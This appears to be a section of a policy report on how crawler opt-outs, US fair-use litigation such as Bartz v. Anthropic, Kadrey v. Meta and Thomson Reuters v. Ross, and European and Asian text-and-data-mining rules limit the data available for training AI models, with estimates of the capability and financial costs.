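*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers, is the best-known audit. It tracked changes in the rules of sites in C4 and two similar corpora. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of all tokens covered by robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost none to more than 5 percent. Among tokens from the most actively maintained sites, the share rose to over a quarter. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of C4.

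Later surveys have very different results because they count different things. Zyte, which sells scraping services, covered 11,100 popular landing pages in its *State of Web Access 2026*. Lawenda's crawl covered 3.4 million mostly small sites in five European countries.

| Population | Date | Share that refuses AI crawlers or training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in FineWeb-Edu | January 2025 | 8% | Fan and colleagues |
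| Popular landing pages | 2026 | 12.7% by name, another 27.2% by barring all bots | Zyte |
| German sites in Common Crawl's lists | October 2026 | 0.7% | Lawenda |
| German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular | October 2026 | 31% | Lawenda |
| Random sample of reachable Slovak sites | October 2026 | 4.3% | Lawenda |

Most of the web remains open to AI crawlers, but the large and professionally run sites are closing. Developers who comply with these restrictions therefore get a different mixture of text as well as less of it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared news sites by reputation. Lawenda cites its finding that, among sites with a robots.txt file, 60 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, while 9 percent of misinformation sites did.

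The platform hosting a site, rather than the site's owner, often makes the choice to refuse AI training. One online-shop platform, Shoptet, accounts for 78 percent of the opt-outs on Lawenda's Czech list and 70 percent on the Slovak one. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that 23 had begun refusing training within the same few weeks in August and September 2026, which suggests that the platform made a single change. On platforms that refuse training by default, 60 to 95 percent of sites carry the refusal, compared with at most 2.1 percent where owners must switch it on. The default therefore probably matters more to the design of an opt-out rule than the wording of the signal, and a handful of companies could close or reopen many sites overnight.

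### What compliance costs in capability

Fan and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The first model's training data included pages from sites that had opted out, and the second's excluded them. The third's also excluded pages from 1,158 news publishers, which made up about another 4 percent of the tokens.

| Training text | Average of ten general tests | MMLU (academic subjects) | Questions on *New York Times* articles |
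|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 42.5% | 32.0% | 28.9% |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8% | 32.0% | 27.5% |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6% | 31.8% | 27.3% |

General ability hardly changed, but these models were too weak for the comparison to show much. On a five-option test of common sense, all three scored about 20 percent, the score expected from guessing. The compliant model's small lead comes from one test, Winogrande, on which it scored 57.5 percent against 52.2. Without Winogrande, it trails by 0.3 points.

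The model without opted-out sites did worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at resisting false claims. A gap also appeared in medicine, but only after much longer training. Fan's team took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised the score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. In the same experiment with a total of only 100 billion tokens, the first score fell slightly and the second rose by only 0.6 points. Short experiments may therefore understate the value of specialist sites, although differences this small between single runs could also be due to chance.

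Removing the news publishers did not hurt performance even on questions about dated facts and political claims, partly because other sites republish the news. Documents that shared a run of 50 words with the *New York Times* site made up 0.354 percent of the full corpus and still 0.267 percent after the opt-outs. Developers can therefore train on some of the newspaper's text even when they exclude its site. The result does not settle the value of fresh reporting, because the questions about dated facts came from edits to Wikipedia, which was never excluded, and no test covered events after the sites closed to crawlers.

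Two other projects trained larger models under strict data rules. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an 8-terabyte collection of only public-domain and openly licensed text, a much narrower rule than honouring opt-outs. The project trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat Llama 1 7B and other models with the same training budget on several standard tests, and the 2-trillion-token model was competitive with models trained on a budget like its own. But the models compared with the 1-trillion-token version date from 2023, so two years of better methods may hide a loss in performance caused by the licensing rule.

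*Apertus* (2025), from the publicly funded Swiss AI Initiative, presents models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team applied robots.txt opt-outs retroactively to old crawls. The larger model matches Llama 3 70B in parameters and tokens, so honouring opt-outs does not prevent training at that scale. The effect on capability is unknown because nobody trained an otherwise identical model with the excluded pages included. Apertus 1.5, the 2026 successor, is also trained on automatically graded tasks, a source of skill that web opt-outs do not affect.

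The gap in general ability is likely to stay small at the frontier. Using the published Chinchilla constants, removing 8 percent of 15 trillion tokens raises the loss by about 0.002, which is roughly how much three weeks of progress lowers it. Repeating some of the remaining text would reverse nearly all of that increase.

Detailed knowledge is different, because larger models retain more of what they read. On Fan's questions about *New York Times* articles, the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 24.4 percent, and the one with 7 billion scored 36.4 percent. A frontier model can therefore lose more when a newspaper or medical publisher blocks crawlers. It can recover some of this knowledge by searching the web as it answers, or its developer can buy a licence and add the text late in training. Old crawls also contain nothing about next year's events, so a news publisher that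 blocks crawlers today keeps some bargaining power over its coverage of those events, at least until other sites repeat the story.

### Who bears the cost

Blocking crawlers also harms researchers and archives, though few site owners object to them. Common Crawl serves both groups as well as AI developers. In Lawenda's survey, between 18 percent (Hungary) and 53 percent (Poland) of the sites that opted out through crawler rules also blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Lists of sites drawn from Common Crawl therefore miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs, which makes it harder to measure how much of the web has closed. In August 2025 Reddit restricted access to its site by the Internet Archive, a digital library, because AI companies had scraped Reddit posts from the archived copies.

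Blocking AI crawlers can also reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land cites a study from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked them lost roughly 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

Closing the web to AI crawlers mainly burdens developers who comply and have little text of their own. Newcomers can get much of the old web from Common Crawl, but only if they are willing to use pages whose owners have since refused AI crawlers. Established companies may hold private crawls from before 2023 that outsiders cannot inspect. Search companies also have an advantage with new pages, because site owners need search crawlers to visit. Lee and Becker argue that this pushes newcomers towards evasion. Cloudflare profits from selling an alternative to evasion, but the incentive to evade is real, and Google's promise not to train on refused pages does not remove them from its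 search index. A rule that covered only future crawling would protect the companies that had already copied the most. To treat newcomers equally, the rule would also have to cover stored copies, and regulators would need a way to find them.

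## Using United States copyright law to keep works out of training

A crawler block protects only pages that a developer has not yet copied, but a copyright owner can also sue a company over files already on its servers. Building a training dataset means copying works, and in the United States copying without the owner's permission infringes copyright unless a defence applies. AI companies rely on fair use as their defence.

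Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts and ideas it conveys. A developer who cannot use a chemistry textbook may still pay a chemist to explain the same reactions in new words. Copyright can therefore make knowledge more expensive to collect, but it cannot keep a subject out of a model.

### The four fair-use factors

A judge weighs four factors, which Tech Policy Press summarises in its account of an early AI case.

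- The purpose and character of the use. A commercial purpose counts against the defendant, while a transformative one, meaning one that differs from the original's purpose, counts in the defendant's favour.
- The nature of the work. Novels receive stronger protection than factual writing.
- The amount taken, judged against what the purpose required.
- The effect on the market for the work.

Developers usually copy whole works for profit, so they need to show that training is transformative and does little harm to the market for the originals. Earlier rulings help both sides. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Google scan millions of library books for a search tool that displayed only snippets. In 2023 the Supreme Court held in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* that adding new meaning to a photograph did not excuse selling the result for much the same purpose as the original.

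The table shows which side each factor favoured in three early rulings on AI training. Authors sued Anthropic and Meta, and the legal publisher Thomson Reuters sued a start-up called Ross.

| Factor | *Bartz v. Anthropic* (training only) | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (trial court) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developer | Developer | Owner |
| Nature of the work | Owner | Owner | Developer |
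| Amount taken | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Market effect | Developer | Developer | Owner |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

In all three cases the winner prevailed on both purpose and market effect, and the nature of the work favoured the loser.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections. It began with Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 titles, then used the far larger Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

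In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled on each of these acts separately. He found training to be fair use because the model learned from the books to write something different, and because the authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies. He also found the scanning to be fair use, since each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought. He did not accept fair use as a defense for downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library.

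JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarises the ruling as allowing training on legally purchased books but not on illegal copies. More precisely, Alsup approved the training and objected to how Anthropic had obtained part of its library. A developer who follows his reasoning must buy one copy of each book but does not need the author's consent.

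The authors also argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more competing works. His view does not bind other judges, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Alsup had treated the downloading as a separate act, while Chhabria judged it by its ultimate purpose of training the models.

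Chhabria rejected two claims of market harm. Llama could not be made to repeat more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, so it did not replace the books by reproducing them. The plaintiffs also could not count lost fees for training licences as harm. Any fair use deprives the owner of a fee that the user might otherwise have paid, so counting such fees would assume that the use was not fair, which was the question before the court.

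Chhabria thought a third argument, market dilution, could often win. A model trained on romance or spy novels can help people produce vast numbers of new ones, which may reduce sales of the originals without copying a sentence from them. He thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was poor because one person with a model can produce far more than any pupil. But the thirteen authors lost because they had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. Chhabria stressed that his decision covered only them, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

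If other courts accept dilution, copyright will most tightly restrict the use of works that compete with a model's output, such as popular fiction and perhaps news. Other works may contribute more to capability. For example, a model may learn a rare skill from a specialised scientific archive, but the archive has weaker protection because it is factual, and a chatbot may do little to reduce its sales.

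### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross wanted to build a competing search engine. *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (Levi, Feirman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Ross first tried to license Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused, and Ross turned to a contractor, LegalEase, for training material.

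The appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how the training worked. LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes and labelled the passages great, good, topical or irrelevant. The program learned from these examples which passages answer a question. The finished product showed users only passages from about ten million public opinions, not headnotes.

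In 2023, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the dispute to a jury. Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, changed his position and ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, points out that Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Chhabria refused to count such harm four months after Bibas's ruling.

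On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, to build a direct competitor. Training was only an intermediate step towards that product, and the court called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

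The court's ruling is narrower than TechSpot's headline that training an AI on someone else's editorial work isn't fair use. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it created no new expression. A chatbot developer can therefore argue that its product writes new text and does not replace most of the works it learned from. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in California or New York, where the largest AI cases are.

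Rights holders still have reason to welcome the ruling. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and publishers, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the court's reasoning threatens generative AI companies too. Ross lost even though it never showed the headnotes to its users. A developer who trains on a newspaper's archive to sell a news service looks quite similar. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that wording gets no protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

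The same court had been friendlier to copying in April. Robertson (2026), in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*, reports that it refused to halt UpCodes' use of copyrighted technical standards and considered that use transformative. The two decisions suggest that competition with the copyright owner matters more to this court than the technology involved.

Even a complete victory for Thomson Reuters would keep little from its competitors. The judicial opinions are public, and a competitor can pay lawyers to write new questions from them. A language model could now write many of those questions.

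### What the Anthropic settlement cost

Anthropic still faced a trial over its pirated library and agreed to settle in August 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets the fund at $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or $3,109 per work before fees and costs. That is about four times the usual statutory minimum of $750.

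Most of the seven million pirated copies earned their authors nothing, because many were duplicates and the settlement covers only books with a standard identification number that the owner had registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the covered works by April 2026, and they withdrew only 1,802 to keep the right to sue separately. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed the settlement's approval.

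The $1.5 billion settlement was a serious expense when Anthropic agreed to it, exceeding the company's revenue of $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. A year later, quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, and the settlement equaled about eight days' revenue. Fortune reported both revenue figures in November 2026 from Anthropic's securities filing. The settlement would also have paid for several frontier training runs, which Epoch AI estimates at hundreds of millions of dollars each.

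A company with that much revenue can afford this, so it does not amount to a ban. Obeying Alsup's rule would also have cost far less. If buying and scanning a book costs $20 (a guess for illustration), the same 482,460 books would have cost about $10 million.

Applying the same rate to all of a model's training data would amount to a ban. At roughly 100,000 tokens per book, Anthropic paid about three cents per token, so a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would cost more than $450 billion.

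The payment did not give Anthropic any right to use the books in future. Owners gave up claims about past copying but kept all claims about the output of Anthropic's models and about any conduct from 25 August 2025 on.

### Destroying files and destroying models

Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies. *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit* notes an exception for scanned copies, which presumably protects the library Anthropic made from purchased books. Anthropic did not have to destroy any model. One author asked for that, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, replied that such requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it.

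Whether Claude was trained on the pirated books is disputed. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic had used pirated copies to train it. Anthropic told the court that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. That statement does not cover unreleased models or Books3, and the judge quoted it without making a finding on it. If the statement is true, destroying the files did not change Anthropic's products.

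US law lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies and of equipment used to make them. Whether this covers a model depends partly on whether its parameters contain the works. The Copyright Office accepted in a 2025 report that they may contain a text the model has memorised. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, it asked for the destruction of the company's GPT models.

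A judge is unlikely to grant such a request against a widely used model. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a plaintiff seeking an injunction has had to show that money would not repair the harm and that the order would not damage the public interest. Most copyright owners in these cases would accept money, and millions of people rely on the products. An order to filter out long quotations, or to stop using certain files in future training, is more plausible.

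There is a precedent outside copyright law for making a company delete its models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built with its users' pictures. Everalbum was a small company that had misled its customers, and it agreed to the terms.

Even if a court ordered a developer to destroy a major model, the order could come too late. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 and waited six years for the appeal ruling. Developers replace their leading models much faster than that, and a new model may have been trained on text that an older one generated, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was. A court also could not recall an open-weight model such as Llama from everyone who has downloaded it.

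### The cases against OpenAI

The largest test is in New York, where one federal judge is hearing the combined suits of newspapers, authors and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, at the start of November. The table applies the rates from the Anthropic case to those 10.8 million works.

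| Amount per work | 482,460 books (Anthropic) | 10.8 million works (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the usual statutory minimum | $0.36 billion | $8.1 billion |
| $3,109, the settlement rate | $1.5 billion | $34 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72 billion | $1.6 trillion |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably far too high because they include a separate award for every work. The law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, which may apply to many newspaper articles. Still, a loss could cost OpenAI far more than Anthropic paid.

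Unlike the authors in the two California cases, the publishers have evidence of a model reproducing their work. The *Times* attached to its complaint 100 examples of GPT-4 repeating its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts to get them. Filters can stop most such copying without removing any articles from the training data, so a ruling based on these examples alone might not restrict training.

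The owners argue more broadly that developers take entire articles to build products that answer readers' questions in place of the newspaper. They can also cite the licences that AI companies already buy as evidence that the loss of licence fees is more than hypothetical. Chhabria's objection weakens this point but does not quite defeat it. Some companies may pay only because they fear losing in court, but others pay for access or for the right to display articles, and those sales don't depend on the law on training.

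The technology companies argue that a model extracts patterns from text and does not republish it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents them, has made this case to the Copyright Office. OpenAI quotes several briefs against the theory of market dilution. Their best argument is that copyright has never protected authors from competition by new works that copy none of their expression. If it did, the first successful spy novelist could object to every later spy novel.

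The Justice Department sided with the developers, telling the judge in its brief that training on copyrighted texts should not expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Copyright Office had taken a more cautious view in a pre-publication report in May 2025. It expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not, and it accepted dilution as a form of market harm. It was most doubtful about fair use when commercial developers copy large numbers of works, especially from illegal sources, to make competing material. Judges may consider both opinions but need not follow either.

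Other suits raise similar questions about different kinds of work. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect pending AI cases to test the reasoning in Ross almost immediately. An appeal from New York would go to the court that approved Google's book scanning in 2015. If appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court would be more likely to take a case.

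### What developers have actually lost

So far these lawsuits have changed how developers obtain books more than whether they use them. Meta won its case on training. Anthropic destroyed its pirated files but already had a library of scanned books, and its 2026 training summary still lists text from physical documents it acquired. Books3 disappeared from its main public host in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group, though anyone who had downloaded it could keep a copy.

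A developer who lost all seven million pirated copies without replacing them would lose about 700 billion tokens, including duplicates, which is under 5 percent of a 15-trillion-token dataset. Based on the published Chinchilla constants, the model's loss would rise by about 0.001, equivalent to less than two weeks of progress.

That estimate may understate the value of books, because they are among the few sources of long, carefully edited text. Meta told the court in Kadrey that a single book changed its model's benchmark scores by less than 0.06 percent, which it considered noise. That figure doesn't show the value of a whole collection, and Meta's staff had put some effort into getting one. The question matters less for printed books, since a developer can buy and scan nearly all of them. But scanning doesn't give developers access to unpublished archives or databases that their owners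 offer only under contract.

Uncertainty about the law has probably deterred small developers more than any judgment has. Ross shut down in early 2021, more than five years before the appeal ruling, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. A start-up cannot set aside billions of dollars for a claim that may prove worthless, and investors know this. But a large company can budget for a settlement, buy licences or scan books while it waits for a ruling.

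Lawsuits also discourage developers from disclosing what they use. Meta named Books3 in its 2023 paper on the first Llama model, and book authors cited that paper when they sued. The paper on Llama 2, published the same month as their suit, described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. If developers keep their sources secret to avoid lawsuits, copyright owners will find it harder to learn which works a model was trained on, and so to bring a claim.

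## Text-and-data-mining rules in Europe and Asia

Most countries outside the United States have no open-ended defence like fair use. Their laws list the kinds of copying that need no permission, and several now include text and data mining, the use of computers to find patterns in large collections of works. Developers can usually apply such an exception with more certainty than fair use's four-factor test, but what it allows varies greatly by country. Copyright owners can refuse in the European Union but mostly cannot in Japan or Singapore. India is considering a rule that would entitle owners to payment but remove their right to refuse.

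### The EU's two exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has a research exception and a general one. Article 3 lets universities, other non-profit research organisations, libraries and museums mine works for scientific research. They need lawful access to the works, but owners cannot opt out, even by contract. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, unless the owner has reserved that right. For works published online, the reservation should be machine-readable. For a printed book, a notice on the copyright page may be enough.

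The AI Act of 2024 added a duty for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting Article 4 opt-outs. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, has a copyright chapter with five commitments:

- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and apply it
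- crawl only lawfully accessible content, without bypassing paywalls, and skip sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers
- obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs
- take steps to stop the model from producing infringing output
- give copyright owners a contact point for complaints.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A fine does not compensate copyright owners, who still have to sue under copyright law.

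### What the courts have decided

| Case | Stage | Opt-outs | Memorised text | Training abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kneschke v. LAION* (Germany) | Appeal ruling, December 2025; further appeal allowed | Must be readable by the machines of the time | Not at issue | Not at issue |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany) | Trial ruling, November 2025 | Not the basis of the ruling | Is a copy | Claim concerned the finished model and its answers |
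| *Like Company v. Google* (EU Court of Justice) | Adviser's opinion, November 2026; judgment pending | Robots.txt is valid; terms of use may be | Not needed to decide the case | Not needed to decide the case |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK) | Trial ruling, November 2025; appeal allowed on one point | No such rule in UK law | Model is not an infringing copy | Getty dropped its training claim |

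The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had published links to nearly six billion captioned images. LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's site to check that it matched its caption. The site's terms of use, written in ordinary English, barred automated programs. A Hamburg court ruled in 2024 that the research exception covered the download. The appeals court agreed and held that the general exception covered it too, because Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably interpret such terms in 2021.

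An Amsterdam court was also strict about the form of an opt-out. In 2024 it ruled against the publisher DPG Media, which had named several AI companies' crawlers in its robots.txt files but not those of the media-monitoring firm it was suing.

*Like Company* is the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court. A Hungarian publisher objects to Google's Gemini chatbot summarising its articles. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes that the publisher relies on a special right over online uses of press publications, not on copyright. Szpunar (2026), the Court's independent adviser on the case, recommends in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the Court focus on the chatbot's answers. He considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained on the articles, and because training is not an online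 use of them.

The Advocate General answered those questions anyway. He thinks the general exception usually permits training on protected works, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the limits he would set. Developers would not be allowed to use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical barriers. They would have to respect opt-outs in robots.txt, and perhaps also those in a site's terms of use, if current crawlers can reliably understand them.

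That last condition could greatly increase the amount of data European developers have to remove. Language models in 2026 can easily read terms that software could not interpret in 2021. In the Data Provenance Initiative's audit, terms of service restricted far more of C4 than robots.txt did. Not all of those terms are valid opt-outs, but the legal status of opt-outs written in plain language may matter more than any new technical signal.

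The opinion does not bind the judges, who may say little about training. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) had urged them to be cautious. The Commission may also change the rules. It consulted on AI and copyright between 29 September and 3 November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). In response, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) complained that opt-outs still have no agreed standard and proposed an EU registry. *Copyright & AI* (Wham, 2026), written for a technology industry project, warned that requiring ineffective opt-out tools would make AI development harder and more expensive.

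Even a clear opt-out does little for an owner who is in no position to use it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with Google, although no competition authority has found that they can.

### Whether a model contains a copy

The German and British courts disagree about whether a model itself can be a copy of its training data. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The Munich court concluded that the lyrics were stored in the models' parameters. It rejected OpenAI's use of the mining exception because it read the exception as covering copying for analysis but not a lasting copy inside the model.

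In the British case, Getty, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK. It then argued that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported. The High Court found that the model's parameters had never contained or stored such a copy. The judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

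Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* reports that most German and international scholars share the Munich court's view, though a minority oppose it. *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026) argues that patterns in a model's parameters are not copies. Google has funded other work by Guadamuz on *Like Company*. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog The IPKat, suggests that a copy exists only if someone can perceive it through normal use of the medium. Under that test, lyrics that appear after a simple prompt might count as a copy, but a text that only a specialist could extract would not.

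This dispute matters for models trained abroad. If a model contains a copy of a song, anyone who hosts or distributes the model in Germany may be copying the song there, wherever the training took place. Otherwise, the song's owner has to sue where the training happened or base a claim on the model's output. But the Munich approach covers only works that a model has memorised, so it does not stop a developer from using millions of other texts to teach a model general skills.

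### The rules in Asia and the United Kingdom

Japan has one of the most permissive rules. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone use a work as far as necessary, for profit or not, if the purpose, such as data analysis, is not to enjoy what the work expresses. Owners have no general right to opt out, but the exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm them. In guidance from 2024, the government gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. It also excludes from the exception training intended to make a model reproduce particular works, and warns developers against knowingly collecting data from pirate sites.

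Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis, including by companies. The user needs lawful access and generally may not knowingly use infringing sources. Contracts cannot override the exception, even if a site's terms forbid mining. Copyright owners can still put their work behind a paywall.

China has no specific mining exception. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to use lawfully sourced data and respect intellectual property. The courts have been more concerned with outputs. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable for an image service that produced pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The court refused to order the company to remove Ultraman images from the training data because the company had not trained the model. Courts in Hangzhou also found a platform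 liable over Ultraman images that year, but suggested that judges should be more lenient about training than about outputs. Such rulings do not bind other Chinese courts, so the law tends to be permissive but is unsettled.

The UK permits mining only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out exception like the EU's, which musicians, publishers and other copyright owners strongly opposed. By March 2026 the government no longer had a preferred option. Commercial training in Britain therefore still generally needs a licence, although Getty's case shows that this requirement does little for owners when the training happens elsewhere.

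An Indian government committee proposed mandatory licensing in December 2025. The proposal would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and copyright owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their global revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to the owners. The technology industry association Nasscom dissented and preferred a text-and-data-mining exception with opt-outs. The news agency ANI has sued OpenAI in Delhi, and OpenAI has argued that Indian courts lack jurisdiction because its servers are abroad.

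### One crawl in Paris, Tokyo and California

Suppose that three companies hold the same 15 trillion tokens. Of these, 1.2 trillion come from sites that refuse AI training in robots.txt, which is 8 percent, the share that Fan and colleagues found in FineWeb-Edu. A million pirated books account for 100 billion tokens. Another 100 billion come from a news archive that its publisher sells for data analysis and that the crawler reached by bypassing a paywall. The rest come from open pages with no such refusal.

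| Material | Paris | Tokyo | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open pages, no refusal | Keep | Keep | Keep if training is fair use |
| Pages refused in robots.txt | Remove or license | Usually keep | Keep if training is fair use |
| Pirated books | Remove; buy or license replacements | Risky to keep | Remove and buy copies, on Judge Alsup's reasoning |
| Paywalled archive | Remove or license | Remove or license | Remove or license |

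If the Paris company buys nothing, it has to remove 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 9 percent. This delays it by three or four weeks, calculated by the earlier method. If terms of service count as opt-outs and cover 45 percent of the crawl, as they did in C4, the delay grows to about five months. Repeating the remaining text would cut that to about three days.

The company could buy the million books and scan them, but it would need a licence for any book whose copyright owner had validly opted out. Buying the books would be enough in California, on Alsup's reasoning. At the earlier illustrative price of $20 each, the books would cost $20 million. Keeping the pirated copies could cost $3.1 billion at the Anthropic settlement's rate.

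The Tokyo company keeps the most text. Its advantage over the Paris company is mainly the 1.2 trillion tokens whose rights holders opted out, and it may have to exclude these if it wants to sell its model in the EU. According to the AI Act's preamble, the duty to respect opt-outs applies wherever the training took place.

### Whether strict rules move training elsewhere

Opponents of strict rules argue that such rules burden only the developers who obey them, while others train in a more permissive country. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a study funded by Meta, warns that technology capital moves easily between countries. It estimates that an unrestricted exception would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035, and that the current opt-out rule preserves €942 billion of that gain. Requiring a licence for every work would be far worse, because each of the many owners could block a project.

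The estimated €258 billion cost of opt-outs is hard to reconcile with the experiments on compliant models, which found almost no loss of general ability. Legal uncertainty and the expense of checking opt-outs may account for some of the difference, but they would be reasons to clarify the rules rather than abolish them.

Getty's case against Stability AI is the best evidence that the location of training matters legally. Stability, a British company, trained its model abroad, and Getty had to abandon its main copyright claim. However, Stability may have chosen the location for the price and supply of computing power rather than because of copyright. Japan and Singapore have had permissive rules for years without becoming home to a leading AI developer, and Mistral still develops models in Paris. Access to chips, electricity, investment and skilled staff probably influences the choice of location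 more than copyright does.

The main reply to the relocation argument is that developers can move their training but still want customers in large markets. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, explains that copyright law normally applies where the copying happens, while the AI Act covers models offered in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may even apply to some models that companies never release publicly.

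However, its extension to training abroad is open to legal challenge. The statement that location does not matter is in the preamble, which cannot create a duty on its own. A Californian company could argue that an EU opt-out does not apply to copies made in California, so its policy need not respect the opt-out there. A court might respond by applying the approach used in other areas of EU law, such as trade marks and database rights, where the location of the targeted customers often decides which law applies. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* describes this approach but shows that the Court has not used it consistently.

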